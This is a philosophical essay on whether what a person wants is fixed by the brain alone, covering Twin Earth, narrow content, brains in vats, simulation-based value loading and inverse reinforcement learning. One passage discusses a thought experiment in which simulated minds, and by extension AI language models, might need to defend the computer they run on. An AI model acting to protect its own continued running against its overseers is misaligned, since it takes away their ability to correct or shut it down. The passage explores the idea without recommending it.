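The best reply Woodling considers is that his verdict confuses two desires. On this reply, the H2O in the bottle fulfils the traveller's desire to quench his thirst, but not his desire for water. Likewise, the end of the pain fulfils the patient's desire for the pain to stop, but not his desire for the arthritis to go away. Woodling compares this to Kripke's claim that people who think they have imagined water being XYZ have really imagined some other liquid that resembles water.

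Woodling answers that the concept a person uses depends on his interests. A thirsty man usually doesn't care whether a liquid is H2O or XYZ, provided that it tastes the same and quenches his thirst. Farkas made a similar point about another of Burge's examples. Someone she calls Sebastian sees small shadows on a wall, and now and then a crack that looks just like a shadow, but he has no tendency to tell them apart by touch or otherwise. Burge thought that Sebastian would acquire the idea of a shadow, and that if he had seen only cracks, he would have acquired the idea of a crack. Farkas thinks he would acquire the same idea either way, and that it would cover both shadows and cracks. Most of us don't distinguish cracks less than half a centimetre deep from deeper ones. If someone happened to have seen only shallow cracks, it would be odd to say that her idea of a crack excluded deep ones.

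Woodling accepts that a person can be wrong about whether his desire has been fulfilled. In his example, a man wants to buy his wife a diamond necklace, but a dishonest jeweller sells him cubic zirconia, and he goes home believing that he got what he wanted. Woodling's test is therefore to tell the person all the facts and see whether he still says that his desire was fulfilled. The man with the necklace would now say that it wasn't, but Woodling expects that the traveller with the bottle would still say that it was.

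The two-desire reply is right that feeling satisfied is not the same as getting what one wanted. If someone told the hiker that her cup had held gin, she would agree that she hadn't had the water she wanted. It is much harder to believe that the traveller would say the same about his bottle. He doesn't go looking for a glass of XYZ, and only the word he used suggests that he has a second, unfulfilled desire. Woodling seems to be right about ordinary thirst.

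An externalist can accept this and say that the bottle story is not a proper Twin Earth case. *Twin Earth, Dry Earth, and Knowing the Width of Water* lists conditions that Paul Boghossian set for such cases. Two of them are that the word must be meant to name a natural kind, such as a chemical substance or a species, and must not be short for a description. If the thirsty man just wants a clear liquid to drink, his desire doesn't meet these conditions.

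Woodling's own necklace provides a case that does. Suppose that the stones jewellers on Twin Earth call "diamonds" are a different mineral, which only a laboratory can tell from diamond. A man on Earth and his internal duplicate on Twin Earth each want to buy "a real diamond", and each buys a stone of the Twin Earth mineral. If they learned all the facts, the man on Earth would say that he hadn't got what he wanted, and the man on Twin Earth would say that he had. By Woodling's test, different things would fulfil their desires, although they were internally identical when they bought the stones.

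We can change the arthritis case in the same way, by choosing a desire that doesn't rest on a mistake. Suppose Burge's patient and his double each leave money for "arthritis research", and in both communities the money goes to a laboratory that studies only muscle pain. Once he knew what the word meant, the patient would probably say that his money had gone to the wrong place, but his double would have no reason to complain.

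An internalist can reply that each buyer wants a stone of the kind that jewellers around here call "diamonds". The buyers then want the same thing, but that description picks out a different mineral on each planet, much as the clue card in the treasure hunt picks out a different tree in each park. Burge had already objected to a similar account of "water". If Adam visited Twin Earth and called the liquid in a stream "water", he would be wrong, though the stuff around him would be XYZ. Unlike "here", "water" doesn't change what it refers to as soon as the speaker travels. The internalist could answer that "here" means the place where the speaker learned the word. This would meet the objection, but it attributes a complicated desire to an ordinary buyer.

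Philosophers do not seem to have published any replies to Woodling, so it is hard to say how many would share his intuitions. He has a good case that someone who is merely thirsty doesn't want H2O in particular. But people sometimes care what a thing is made of, or want whatever experts mean by a word. When they do, the classic cases still give some support to externalism about desires.

### What a thing is made of and what people call it

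Unlike the thermostat argument, these cases do not depend on what a desire brings about. Oscar and his double each walk to a river, drink and stop being thirsty. Neither could notice any difference between the effects of their desires, and Putnam's conclusion depends on what the liquid is made of. Burge's case depends on how other people use a word. Burge remarks that the patient could have died right after telling the doctor of his fear, before the doctor's answer had any effect on him. A philosopher could therefore reject the premise that a desire's outside effects determine its content and still accept what Putnam and Burge say.

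The two lines of argument can give different answers. If thirst is a desire for whatever normally ends it, and we describe its effect as quenching thirst, then either liquid will do and the two Oscars want the same thing. To say that they want different things, a functionalist has to describe the effects more finely, so that drinking H2O and drinking XYZ count as different results. The difference between the thermostats was obvious to anyone in the room, but the two Oscars might have no reason to think they wanted different things until a chemist analyzed the liquids.

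## Content that the brain could fix alone

Many internalists accept that the man on Earth and the man on Twin Earth who each want "a real diamond" want different minerals, but say that their desires still share a narrow content. Like the clue card in the treasure hunt, this content picks out different things in different places. Unlike the card, a brain has no words written on it, so internalists have to explain what narrow content is and how a brain could fix it.

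Desires for things that don't exist give one reason to look for content that the brain could fix alone. Suppose a man sits up all night in an old house because he wants to see a ghost. There are no ghosts, so nothing in his environment can help fix the content of his desire as H2O helps fix the content of Oscar's. Yet his desire has a content and explains why he is still awake. Gabriel Segal, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* reports, suspects that content independent of the environment also explains what people do when they think about real things. An externalist can answer that the man got his idea of a ghost from other people, so the case isn't decisive.

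### Fodor's function

In 1987 Jerry Fodor proposed that narrow content is a function that takes a context and returns the wide content a thought would have in that context. A context includes a person's current surroundings and those in which she acquired her concepts. For Oscar's desire, the function returns a desire for H2O given Earth and a desire for XYZ given Twin Earth. His double's desire has the same function, so the two men share a narrow content.

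We can write this in the earlier notation, where W(b, e) is what a person with internal state b wants in environment e. For a fixed b, let

N(e) = W(b, e).

Any two people with the same b must have the same function N. Minimal holism is only the claim that N gives different results for at least two environments, so a holist can consistently accept that N exists.

Fodor himself saw two problems with narrow content. Nobody can say what the narrow content of a thought is, because the English words we would use, such as "water", have wide content. And without a context, narrow content doesn't determine what would fulfil a desire. If Oscar and his double both care which liquid they get, a glass of XYZ fulfils the double's desire but not Oscar's. According to Chalmers (2002, *The Components of Content*), Fodor later rejected narrow content for the second reason.

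Ned Block raised the further problem of what has to stay the same from one context to the next. Suppose a pattern of nerve cells works like a word in Oscar's thinking. The same pattern might stand for steel in another creature. If only the pattern has to be present, Oscar's function will sometimes return a desire for steel. If the pattern also has to be about H2O, the function returns a desire for H2O in every context, and Oscar's double no longer shares it. If the narrow content has to stay the same, its definition is circular.

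The function N avoids this by keeping the whole internal state the same, much as Stephen White suggested in 1982. But then two hikers who both want water share no narrow content unless their brains work alike in every respect. And whenever one of them learns something, the narrow content of all her desires changes. This kind of content would be little use for comparing what different people want.

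### Two ways of considering Twin Earth

David Chalmers and Frank Jackson avoid Block's problem by using intensions instead of placing a copy of the thought in other surroundings. An intension is a function from possible worlds to what a term or thought picks out in each. For example, the intension of "the inventor of the zip" maps each world to whoever invented the zip there.

Chalmers thinks that the concept of water has two intensions, because we can consider a world like Twin Earth in two ways. We can consider it as actual, by supposing that it might turn out to be the world we live in. If chemists announced tomorrow that the liquid in our rivers is and always has been XYZ, we would conclude that water is XYZ. Or we can consider it as counterfactual, by taking it for granted that our rivers contain H2O and asking what would have been the case if they had contained XYZ. If Putnam is right,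 they would have contained something like water, but not water. When Oscar says "I want water", the two ways give these results:

| World | What the thought picks out if that world is actual | What it picks out there once Earth is held fixed as actual |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | H2O | H2O |
| Twin Earth | XYZ | H2O |

Chalmers calls the first column the epistemic intension and the second the subjunctive intension. Oscar's double would give the same answers as Oscar in the first column, but in the second he would answer XYZ both times, because he would hold Twin Earth fixed as the actual world. So the epistemic intension is narrow, and the subjunctive intension is wide.

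In one example, Chalmers tests this with the thought "there is water in my pool". Suppose XYZ fills the rivers and lakes of Twin Earth, but the pool contains H2O. If Oscar or his double learned that he was in this situation, he should conclude that there was no water in his pool.

If Earth and Twin Earth are planets in the same universe, Oscar could know everything about that universe and still not know which liquid was water, because he might not know which planet he was on. Chalmers therefore uses centred worlds, which are possible worlds marked with a particular person and time. He calls them scenarios.

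Desires need something more complicated. In a footnote, Chalmers gives the example of someone who wishes he were two inches taller. Whether a possible situation would fulfil this wish depends on how tall he actually is, since being five foot eight is enough if he is five foot six but not if he is six foot. The content therefore needs two inputs, a scenario V that we suppose to be actual and a possible world W:

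D(V, W) = whether W would fulfil the desire, supposing that V is actual.

Oscar's desire for water counts as fulfilled in worlds where he drinks H2O if V is Earth, and in worlds where he drinks XYZ if V is Twin Earth. His double's desire has the same D.

Chalmers would deny that the man who wants a diamond needs to have a complicated thought about local jewellers. A phrase like "the clear, drinkable liquid around here" only roughly describes an intension. The buyer doesn't have to think of any such phrase, as long as he could work out which stones were diamonds if someone told him enough about his surroundings. His intension consists of the answers he would reach by ideal reasoning. Similarly, the patient who leaves money for arthritis research and his double share a content that picks out whatever disease the people around each of them call "arthritis".

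The descriptions of the scenarios cause more trouble, because the two men would understand them differently if they contained words like "water". Chalmers therefore limits the descriptions to neutral terms, for which nobody could construct a Twin Earth case, and words like "I" and "now". Even "liquid" may not be neutral, because people on some planet might use it for very fine sand. Several critics doubt that there are enough neutral terms to describe a whole world.

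### Jackson on what Twin Earth shows

In *Narrow Content and Representation*, a 2003 lecture, Jackson argues that Twin Earth is not evidence for externalism, though externalists usually treat it as such. He thinks representing means dividing possibilities into those that fit and those that don't. A belief divides them by how someone takes things to be, and a desire by how she would like them to be. He concentrates on beliefs but intends the argument to cover desires too.

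Jackson imagines that he and a double each believe that there is an apple on his own head. One belief could be true and the other false, because they are about different heads, but the two men take their situations to be exactly alike. Jackson then considers what "water" could mean. If it means anything watery, or any natural kind that is often watery, it covers both H2O and XYZ on both planets. If it means the only kind that is often watery, it covers nothing, since there are two such kinds. Oscar and his double refer to different liquids only if "water" means the watery kind that is related to the speaker in a certain way. In that case, as with the apples, the two men represent their situations in the same way.

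An externalist may reply that the men refer to different liquids because they have had contact with different liquids, whatever "water" means. Jackson answers with an example in which scientists on the two planets notice a gap in their periodic tables and infer that another element exists, which they call "elusium". Both groups are right, but the elements are different, and no one has ever interacted with either. Contact therefore can't explain why the two groups' words refer to different things.

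Jackson, an internalist, compares content to lactose intolerance, which a person's exact duplicate would share even if the two lived in different places. But he finds it implausible that people with identical insides in different possible worlds must have the same beliefs. So he claims only that moving a person around within one world can't change what she believes unless it changes her internally. This claim is weaker than the internalist equation W(b, e₁) = W(b, e₂) if e₁ and e₂ can belong to worlds with different laws of nature.

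### Ku's theory of meaning

June Ku relied on intensions in the 2021 exchange and tried to explain how a brain comes to have them. Ku suggested that the simplest states with content refer only to their own sensory occurrence, so a sensation of coolness in the mouth would at first stand just for itself. Reference to outside things comes from how a creature reasons. If its reasoning follows the rules of cause and effect, we may explain its behaviour better by giving one of its thoughts the content "the cause of this sensation" than by giving it the content "this sensation". More complicated contents are logical and causal combinations of these. For example, the content of a thought about water might be "whatever causes this look and this taste and ends this thirst".

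On this approach, we could ask how the hiker would react to a pill that made her mouth feel cool and wet. If she refused it and kept looking for the stream, that would suggest she wanted the cause of the sensation rather than the sensation itself. Her brain alone would determine which of these she wanted, although what the cause was would depend on the stream.

Ku thought the commenter was relying on a causal theory of reference, and replied that meaning involves more than reference. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may well apply to exactly the same animals, but they differ in meaning. Their intensions differ too, because in some possible worlds, some animals have a heart but no kidneys. Ku added that intensions, unlike reference, don't depend on the external world.

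The example supports the first of these claims but not the second. The subjunctive intension in the table is also an intension, and it depends on the world. A holist can agree that "heart" and "kidney" have different intensions and still say that "water" has different intensions on the two planets. Ku needs the epistemic intension to get narrow content, and the heart and kidney example doesn't show that the brain alone fixes that intension.

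The commenter denied holding a causal theory of reference and said their view was closer to Ku's, which builds reference out of descriptions. The commenter doubted the idea of a better explanation. Someone who tracked particles, like Dennett's Martians, would not need to attribute thoughts to the hiker, so the commenter asked for whom "the cause of this sensation" is the better explanation. An internalist can answer that we should judge everyone by the same standard, which would give internal duplicates the same content, but the standard also has to pick out one interpretation.

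### The many-interpretations objection

Putnam's model-theoretic argument later provided a general reason to doubt that the brain could fix content alone. Suppose we have interpreted all the hiker's beliefs in the obvious way, so that her thoughts about streams are about streams. We could then pair each thing with a different thing, its partner, so that no two things share a partner. Next, we could reinterpret each of her names as standing for the partner of what it stood for before, and each of her general terms as applying to the partners of what it applied to before.

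Each thing a has a partner, p(a). On the old interpretation, the belief that a is F is true if a is one of the Fs. On the new one, it is true if p(a) is one of the partners of the Fs, which is so in exactly the same cases. The same goes for relations and for more complicated beliefs. All her beliefs keep their truth values and logical connections, but the thoughts that were about the stream may now be about a boulder in Peru. Papineau's swap of figs for pebbles was a small example. If the brain provides only a pattern of inferences, that pattern fits both interpretations.

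Ku's theory rules out many of these swaps. The sensations refer to themselves, so we can't give them a new reference, and the boulder doesn't cause them. But we still have to explain why the hiker's idea of a cause is about causation. We can use partners to define a substitute relation, which holds between the partners of two events whenever the first event causes the second. This relation has the same structure as causation, so it obeys the same axioms. We could add that her idea refers to causation because causation produced it, but Putnam would say that this just adds another sentence to the theory, and that we can reinterpret that sentence like the rest.

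David Lewis replied to Putnam that some interpretations are better than others because they use more natural properties and relations. We should prefer causation to the substitute because causation is a real feature of the world and the substitute is an artificial construction. An internalist can accept this reply, because it treats internal duplicates alike. A holist might prefer to say that the hiker's thoughts are about streams because she has drunk from them. But Putnam aimed his argument at that kind of theory too, so his argument gives no particular support to holism.

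Chalmers assumes that a person can consider hypotheses about the world, and defines the content of her other thoughts by what she should conclude from those hypotheses. The hypotheses must already have content, and he doesn't say in detail what in the brain gives it to them. He expects that explaining this in natural terms would be a major project. Other internalists think that conscious experience has content in its own right and depends only on what is inside the person. Both claims are controversial. Even if they are true, they apply most clearly to perception. It is less obvious that the feeling of wanting a diamond, if there is one, would settle what a diamond is.

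### Narrow content and action

Chalmers's main argument for narrow content is that it explains behaviour better than wide content does. Suppose a woman wants Superman's autograph. She will cross the road if she thinks Superman is on the other side, but perhaps not if she thinks Clark Kent is there. The two beliefs have the same wide content, since they are about the same man, but different narrow contents. Conversely, Oscar and his double have desires with different wide contents but the same narrow content, and they both walk to the river.

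One could object that Oscar goes to get H2O and his double goes to get XYZ. Chalmers answers that their present surroundings explain this difference, because the double would drink H2O if he were where Oscar is. Egan makes a very similar point about the answering machines.

Chalmers's definition is too coarse to explain everything people do, because it assumes ideal reasoning. Suppose a man wants a raffle ticket with a prime number. He sees that one ticket is number 997 but doesn't realise that 997 is prime, so he leaves it. The ticket's number is prime in every scenario in which it is 997, so on this definition his belief that it is 997 rules out its not being prime. Nothing in the content of that belief explains why he didn't take the ticket. Chalmers acknowledges this limitation and thinks a more fine-grained kind of narrow content could deal with it. Subjunctive intensions have the same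 problem.

Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne made a more general attack in their book *Narrow Content* (2018). They accept that we can assign narrow contents to thoughts but doubt that doing so is useful. To be useful, they say, a thought's content should at least determine whether the thought is true, given the circumstances in which it occurs. Suppose two duplicates in the same world sit in identical offices, and each thinks "I am in room 250". If only one of them is right, the content they share can't explain the difference unless we also take into account who is thinking. Centred worlds take this into account, but Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne describe a case that centred worlds can't handle.

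Mirror Man has a perfectly symmetrical brain. He has two matching thoughts, one in each half, and would express both by saying "Kit is human". One thought is about a person on his left, and the other is about a wax model on his right. The thoughts match in every internal respect, so they have the same narrow content. They occur in the same person at the same time, but one is true and the other is false. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne argue that adding further inputs, such as a location, only leads to new counterexamples. Adding the thought itself as an input would work, but they think this makes truth relative in an unattractive way.

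The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Anandi Hattiangadi suggests treating the two halves of Mirror Man's brain as separate thinkers. Chalmers and Ethan Jerzak question whether mirror images match in every respect. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have other examples that these replies don't cover. Jerzak also suggests assigning content to the person as a whole instead of to each thought. In a 2021 reply to Alex Byrne, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne conceded that some of their objections to this approach were not decisive, and that Mirror Man would not be a problem for one version of it. Chalmers also proposes a weaker internalism, on which content can depend on which particular thought it belongs to, but not on anything outside the person. Exact duplicates might then differ in content, but he considers the view "internalist enough to be interesting".

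The case is less of a problem for the explanation of action than for the account of truth and satisfaction. Suppose Mirror Man has two matching desires, each of which he would express by saying "I want Kit to wave back". He would presumably wave with both hands, and the content the desires share explains this. But that shared content doesn't explain why the person on his left could fulfil one desire, while the wax model on his right could never fulfil the other.

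### Giving the thermostats narrow content

By definition, two thermostats with identical switches in identical states have the same narrow content, even if one runs a heater and the other an air conditioner. If their goals differ, the difference must be in their wide content. On Fodor's proposal, the thermostats would share a function that returns the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees if the switch runs a heater, and some other goal, or none, if it runs an air conditioner. But this function only lists what the switch would be for with each machine, which gives us no reason to say that the switch has a goal of its own.

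Chalmers's method doesn't apply, because a thermostat can't consider what would follow if it were connected to an air conditioner. Ku's theory doesn't help either, since what happens to the sensor's reading also depends on the machine.

Dennett proposed in 1982 that we could describe how the world is from a creature's point of view by finding the environments to which it is ideally suited. The switch seems better suited to a room with a heater. But a creature does well in an environment when its actions there satisfy its desires, so we would need to know the thermostat's goal before we could say which room suits it. The physics teacher who wants to demonstrate an unstable system would say that it works best with the air conditioner. Critics have raised a different problem about beliefs. A man who believes that a killer is after him would do better in a world without one, so the proposal seems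 to get his belief wrong.

The thermostats don't show that people lack narrow content, because the hiker can think about what she would want if the stream turned out to be dry or poisonous, and a thermostat can't. But a fixed response to a signal doesn't seem to be enough for any useful kind of narrow content, so the internalist has to rely on the more complicated things people's brains do.

### What each side can grant

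If narrow content exists, the brain fixes a rule for what would satisfy a person in each world, but we still need to know about the person's world to apply it. Suppose a friend on a distant planet knows everything about Oscar's brain but nothing about Earth, and wants to send him water. If Oscar is just thirsty, H2O and XYZ may satisfy him equally well under the rule. If he wants real water, the rule picks out whatever fills the rivers where he comes from, and she can't send that until she finds out what it is.

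A holist and an internalist can agree that Oscar and his double share this rule and that they want different liquids in the wide sense. They can still disagree about whether the rule or wide content is more basic. Fodor's function has wide contents as its outputs, so we can't say what the function is until we know how people's surroundings give their thoughts content, which fits the holist's view. Chalmers thinks the rule comes first and wide content results from applying it to the actual world. His view requires something inside the person to give the rule its content, and internalists don't agree on what that is.

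## Brains in vats and simulated people

Dennett thought it would be very hard to give a human brain new surroundings without the brain noticing. Philosophers have long imagined doing this with a scientist who keeps a brain alive in a vat and connects its nerves to a computer that simulates a world. The computer sends the brain the signals it would receive if it were in that world. When the brain sends a signal to lift an arm, an arm goes up in the simulation. If the simulation is good enough, the brain could go through exactly the same states as the brain of someone really walking in the sun.

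Suppose Nora, who has lived an ordinary life, wants to see her friend Ruth. Vat-Nora's brain matches Nora's at every moment, but it has always been in a vat, connected to a simulation, and the only Ruth she has met is in that simulation. Vat-Nora has no body, so an internalist who counts the whole body as internal can say that the two differ internally. The case therefore tests only the claim that the brain alone determines what someone wants.

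### Wanting to see a friend

Most people's first reaction is probably that Vat-Nora is deluded. She wants to see a flesh-and-blood friend, and she has never had one, so nothing in the simulation could fulfil her desire.

Putnam disagreed in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Using a causal theory of reference, he concluded that if someone who has always been a brain in a vat thinks "I am a brain in a vat", her thought is false, because her word "vat" refers to the vats in her simulated world, and she isn't in one. Putnam was writing about beliefs, but his reasoning also applies to desires. Vat-Nora's causal connections are with processes in the computer, so her word "Ruth" would refer to whatever in the computer produces her experiences of Ruth, and "friend" to that and similar things. A simulated visit from Ruth would therefore give Vat-Nora what she wanted.

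In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers (2003) also thinks most of Vat-Nora's beliefs are true, but he doesn't think a causal theory of reference can show this. He points out that terms such as "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, referred to nothing despite many causal connections with the world. He starts instead from three claims about our own world: computation underlies the particles that physicists study, our minds are outside physical space but interact with it, and beings outside that space created it. We can't rule out any of these, and if they were true there would still be tables, though we would have learned something surprising about what tables are made of. Chalmers argues that if we have always lived in a simulation, all three are true. So we should say that people who have always lived in one have mostly true beliefs about their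 world, which is made of bits.

Chalmers rejects the objection that a simulated table is not a table. He argues that any computation detailed enough to simulate physics could turn out to underlie our own physics, and that it wouldn't matter what ran the computation or why anyone had built it. In a talk, Gaultier (2023) questions one of the arguments for this view. He also suggests that if Vat-Nora's ordinary beliefs are true for Chalmers's reasons, so are her beliefs about the fundamental nature of reality, which Chalmers thinks she could get wrong. Chalmers extends the view in his book *Reality+*. According to a review in Commonweal, the book argues that living in a simulation would not make people's lives less valuable or meaningful.

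So far, Chalmers and Putnam agree about what would satisfy Vat-Nora, but they disagree about the word "friend". Chalmers thinks that when she says Ruth has brown hair, she means simulated hair, and she is right. But he doesn't think "friend" changes its meaning so easily, because there seem to be no Twin Earth cases for it. If Vat-Nora means by "friend" what Nora means, she hasn't seen a friend unless Ruth has a mind. Ruth could have one if she is another brain connected to the same simulation, or if she is a computer program and such programs can be conscious.

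Woodling's test of telling people all the facts supports Chalmers here. If Vat-Nora learned that Ruth was made of bits, she might be astonished but still be glad to have seen her. If she learned that no one had ever been there, she would surely say that she had not seen a friend, much as people who refuse Nozick's experience machine would expect to miss their real friends.

This helps internalists, because wanting to see a friend is a general desire, the kind of case they need. On Chalmers's view, the surroundings determine whether that desire is fulfilled but not what it is for. Wanting to see Ruth in particular does depend on the surroundings, but so does the hiker's desire to drink from her sister's flask, which few internalists worry about. Wanting to wash one's hair is a better example for the holist. That desire is general too, and Chalmers's account implies that Nora's is about ordinary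 hair and Vat-Nora's is about simulated hair, although he thinks the two women's thoughts also share a narrow content.

### A brain that someone moved yesterday

Now suppose that Nora has lived outside a vat all her life, and that last night someone put her brain in one while she slept. This morning she wants to see Ruth. A simulated Ruth comes to lunch and Nora enjoys herself, but it seems clear that she hasn't got what she wanted, because she wanted to see the woman she has known for years.

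Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion about someone who was put into a simulation the day before and thinks he is gambling in Las Vegas. His idea of the external world refers to the world where he has spent most of his life, so he is thinking of the real Las Vegas and is wrong about where he is. His older beliefs, such as that there is water in the oceans, are still true. Replacing a brain's whole environment therefore doesn't immediately change what the person wants, as Harman's rule about normal connections also implies. The person's wants might change eventually, if externalists are right about what happens to the traveller who moves to Twin Earth without noticing.

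Chalmers also considers someone who was created recently, with a full set of memories, and put into an equally new simulation. He thinks this person would have many false beliefs about the past but mostly true ones about the present. A holist can use this kind of case to make a cleaner comparison. Nora, who was moved last night, and a duplicate created last night could have matching brains and be connected to simulations that match in every detail. Yet when each asks for a glass of water, Nora's word "water" still refers to the stuff in real rivers, whereas the duplicate's refers to the simulated kind, because she has never had contact with any other. If what they want depends on what their words refer to, the two women want different things, and only their different pasts explain why.

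Woodling would reply that someone who is merely thirsty doesn't care which kind she gets. Papineau too makes content depend on the past, but the example supports him less than it may seem to. On his theory, a newly created duplicate, like Swampman, wants nothing, whereas on Chalmers's view she can think about her surroundings from the start.

### The temperature of the bedroom and of the computer

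Abram Demski, who writes about AI, has described a thought experiment by his collaborator Sahil in which the simulated person is a copy. Nora is in bed, adjusting her blankets and wondering whether to close the window. Without her knowledge, an alien superintelligence scans her, her room and perhaps the whole Earth, molecule by molecule, and runs a perfect simulation of them on a computer. The simulated Nora goes on adjusting her simulated blankets, but if the computer overheats, it will stop working and she will cease to exist. Sahil argues that her thoughts about temperature now refer to simulated temperature, so she can't look after the computer's temperature, which her survival depends on.

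Sahil thinks this is a weakness in the idea that a mind is a computation. Because the same program can run on many different machines, a simulated person's thoughts may have no connection with the machine that keeps her running. He expects today's AI language models to have similar trouble defending themselves. He claims that the gap is difficult to close, but not that it is impossible.

Demski thinks it would be easier, because we could just tell the copy about the computer. One commenter pointed out that simulated temperature plays the same role for the copy as real temperature plays for Nora. If her simulated bedroom got cold enough, her simulated cells would fail and she would die in the simulation, so she has good reason to keep warm. Another commenter thought that many copies of themselves were probably in simulations already, and that these copies could still defend themselves by working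 out who might be running them and why.

Sahil's claim about the content of the copy's thoughts isn't obviously right. The copy is new, like the duplicate created last night, but the scan gave her memories from a life on Earth. If those memories anchor her thoughts, as Nora's memories anchor hers after the move to the vat, her word "temperature" still means ordinary temperature. The alien computer has a temperature in that sense, so she could think about its temperature, though she would be wrong to think that her bedroom was cold.

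The comment about the role of simulated temperature is also about content, since it gives a functionalist good reason to say that the copy has real desires about her simulated room. But externalists can still deny that these desires have the same content as Nora's, just as they deny that Oscar's desires have the same content as his double's.

Demski's reply, however, concerns only what the copy knows. A woman whose boiler is leaking carbon monoxide may also spend the night adjusting her blankets. She ignores the boiler because she doesn't know about the leak, and nobody would conclude that she doesn't want to live. Similarly, the copy would presumably want the computer to stay cool once she learned that her life depended on it. The commenter who reasons about possible simulators shows that the copy might even suspect this without being told.

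If Sahil is right about her words, it may be harder to tell her. On Putnam's theory, if she had always been in the simulation, her word "computer" would refer to simulated computers. But Chalmers counts "computer" among the words that keep their meaning, so on his view we could explain her situation to her in her own language.

Sahil sees the same dilemma here as in the case of a patient whose neurons someone has secretly replaced with artificial ones. If nobody tells her, she won't know to warn the doctors before a brain scan. If somebody tells her, her brain is no longer in the state it would have been in with natural neurons. Similarly, once Nora's copy knows about the computer, her brain no longer matches Nora's, and an internalist can explain her new desire by what she has learned.

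### Simulating someone to find out what she values

Some proposals for making AI safe rely on a simulated person's judgement. Nick Bostrom's term "indirect normativity" covers attempts to give an AI a method for working out what is good instead of a finished list of values. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) set out what was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal of this kind that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

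A blog post, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), summarises the proposal. We make a mathematical model of one person's brain and specify an environment in which it would spend centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's goal is to maximise the utility function (a rule for scoring outcomes) that the simulated person would arrive at. The AI need not run the simulation to have this goal. "The number of primes below 2^(2^100)" defines an exact number, even though it is very hard to calculate. Similarly, the AI could try to estimate what the simulated person would decide.

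If holism is true, a perfect model of a person's brain is not enough to determine what the simulated person wants, because that also depends on her simulated surroundings. Suppose a simulated Nora decides, after three hundred years, that clean rivers matter most. At first, her word "rivers" probably refers to the rivers she remembers. After three centuries beside simulated ones, it may refer to those instead. An AI that predicted her decision without anyone running the simulation, and took her at her word, might then try to keep the simulated rivers clean rather than the real ones.

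The designers could avoid this mistake by telling Nora why they are simulating her, so that she can say she means the rivers in the world she came from. An internalist might prefer to apply the narrow content of her conclusion to our world. With either method, the AI has to know about Nora's original surroundings as well as her brain.

A change that came from what her desires do would be harder to correct for. Suppose that before the scan she wanted her neighbours' respect, and that her desire had this content partly because of how it worked among real neighbours. If she then spends three hundred years alone in a simulated study, the study becomes her normal environment. On a long-arm view, the same brain state might become a desire for something else, or for nothing in particular, and then no translation of her words would recover what she used to want. Giving her company would help, but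 if Chalmers is right about friends, the designers would have to simulate people with minds.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* also argues that choices about the model are choices about values. We might leave out hunger because hungry people tend to be less charitable and think less clearly, but being able to suffer hunger may be part of what makes people care about others who are hungry. The author also thinks best on a walk or lying face down on a couch, so the model may need legs and a couch. Any of these choices might change what the simulated person decides after hundreds of years. The author grants that nearly everyone might reach the same conclusions given enough time, but isn't certain enough of this to bet the future on it.

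Internalists can share this worry, because someone who never felt hungry would soon have a different brain from someone who did. They can also share June Ku's doubts about Christiano's proposal. Ku asks whether simulated people would become wiser, or would keep their moral blind spots, slowly go mad in such strange circumstances, or turn into different people whose values no longer reflected those of the originals. A simulation of the whole person also includes the biases that Ku's own method is meant to exclude.

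Holism makes it harder to deal with both problems at once. To preserve what Nora's desires are about, the designers could recreate her home town in as much detail as possible, including all her neighbours. But then they would also recreate the gossip, rivalries and fear of disapproval, which are among the influences on her moral views that Ku wants to leave out.

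## Why a complete description of the brain can leave several sets of values possible

Suppose an observer has a complete description of Nora's brain and still can't say what she values. The observer may not know what her actions lead to in the world around her, or how good she is at getting what she wants. Learning about her surroundings would show what her actions lead to, but not which of them are mistakes.

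Computer scientists have studied both problems, mostly through behaviour. They call what an agent does in each situation its policy, and formally represent what it wants with a reward function, which scores outcomes. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer the reward function from the policy. Different brains could follow the same policy, so an observer who can see inside the brain may do better than these results suggest.

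### One policy in two environments

Nora uses a drinks machine with two buttons and always presses the left one. Call pressing the left button action a and pressing the right one action b. In environment 1, a leads to state S, in which she has tea, and b leads to state T, in which she has coffee. In environment 2, someone has connected the buttons the other way round. Let her get a reward of 1 each time she arrives in S and 0 each time she arrives in T, and let each reward count for nine-tenths as much as the same reward one step earlier. In environment 1, always pressing the left button is worth

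1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

In environment 2 it is worth 0, because she only ever gets coffee. If the reward is for coffee instead, the two values are swapped.

| What Nora wants | Value of "always a" in environment 1 | Value of "always a" in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tea (S) | 10 | 0 |
| Coffee (T) | 0 | 10 |

Nobody could get more than 10 in either environment, so "always a" is the best policy both for someone who wants tea in environment 1 and for someone who wants coffee in environment 2. An observer who knew only the policy would have to look at the environment to tell which drink the person wants, just as they would have to look at the wiring to tell what a thermostat is for.

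This doesn't show that Nora wants different things in the two environments, because she may want tea in both and not know that someone has changed the buttons. A complete description of her brain would include her beliefs about the machine, and an observer who could read those beliefs might not need to see the machine. But reading them isn't straightforward, because holists and internalists disagree about what makes a belief be about tea.

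Economists who infer preferences from behaviour face the same difficulty. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behaviour alone doesn't determine a person's rewards, her beliefs about what her actions lead to, and how much she discounts the future. One solution is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. This strong assumption would give the wrong answer about a tea drinker who hadn't noticed the new wiring.

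### Watching someone in several environments

Even when the observer knows the environment and the agent always makes the best choice, observing the agent in one environment is rarely enough to determine its values. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also care a little about another square, y, that it passes on the way. An experimenter can find out which is true by moving the walls. In one maze, the agent chooses y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11 steps away. If it discounts rewards as Nora does and can stay at whichever square it reaches, y must be worth at least 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, times as much as x.

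Some ambiguity remains whatever the experimenter does. An agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states makes the same choices in every environment as one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh consider this harmless, like giving a price in cents instead of dollars. Also, an agent that valued every state equally might do anything, including what the observer saw.

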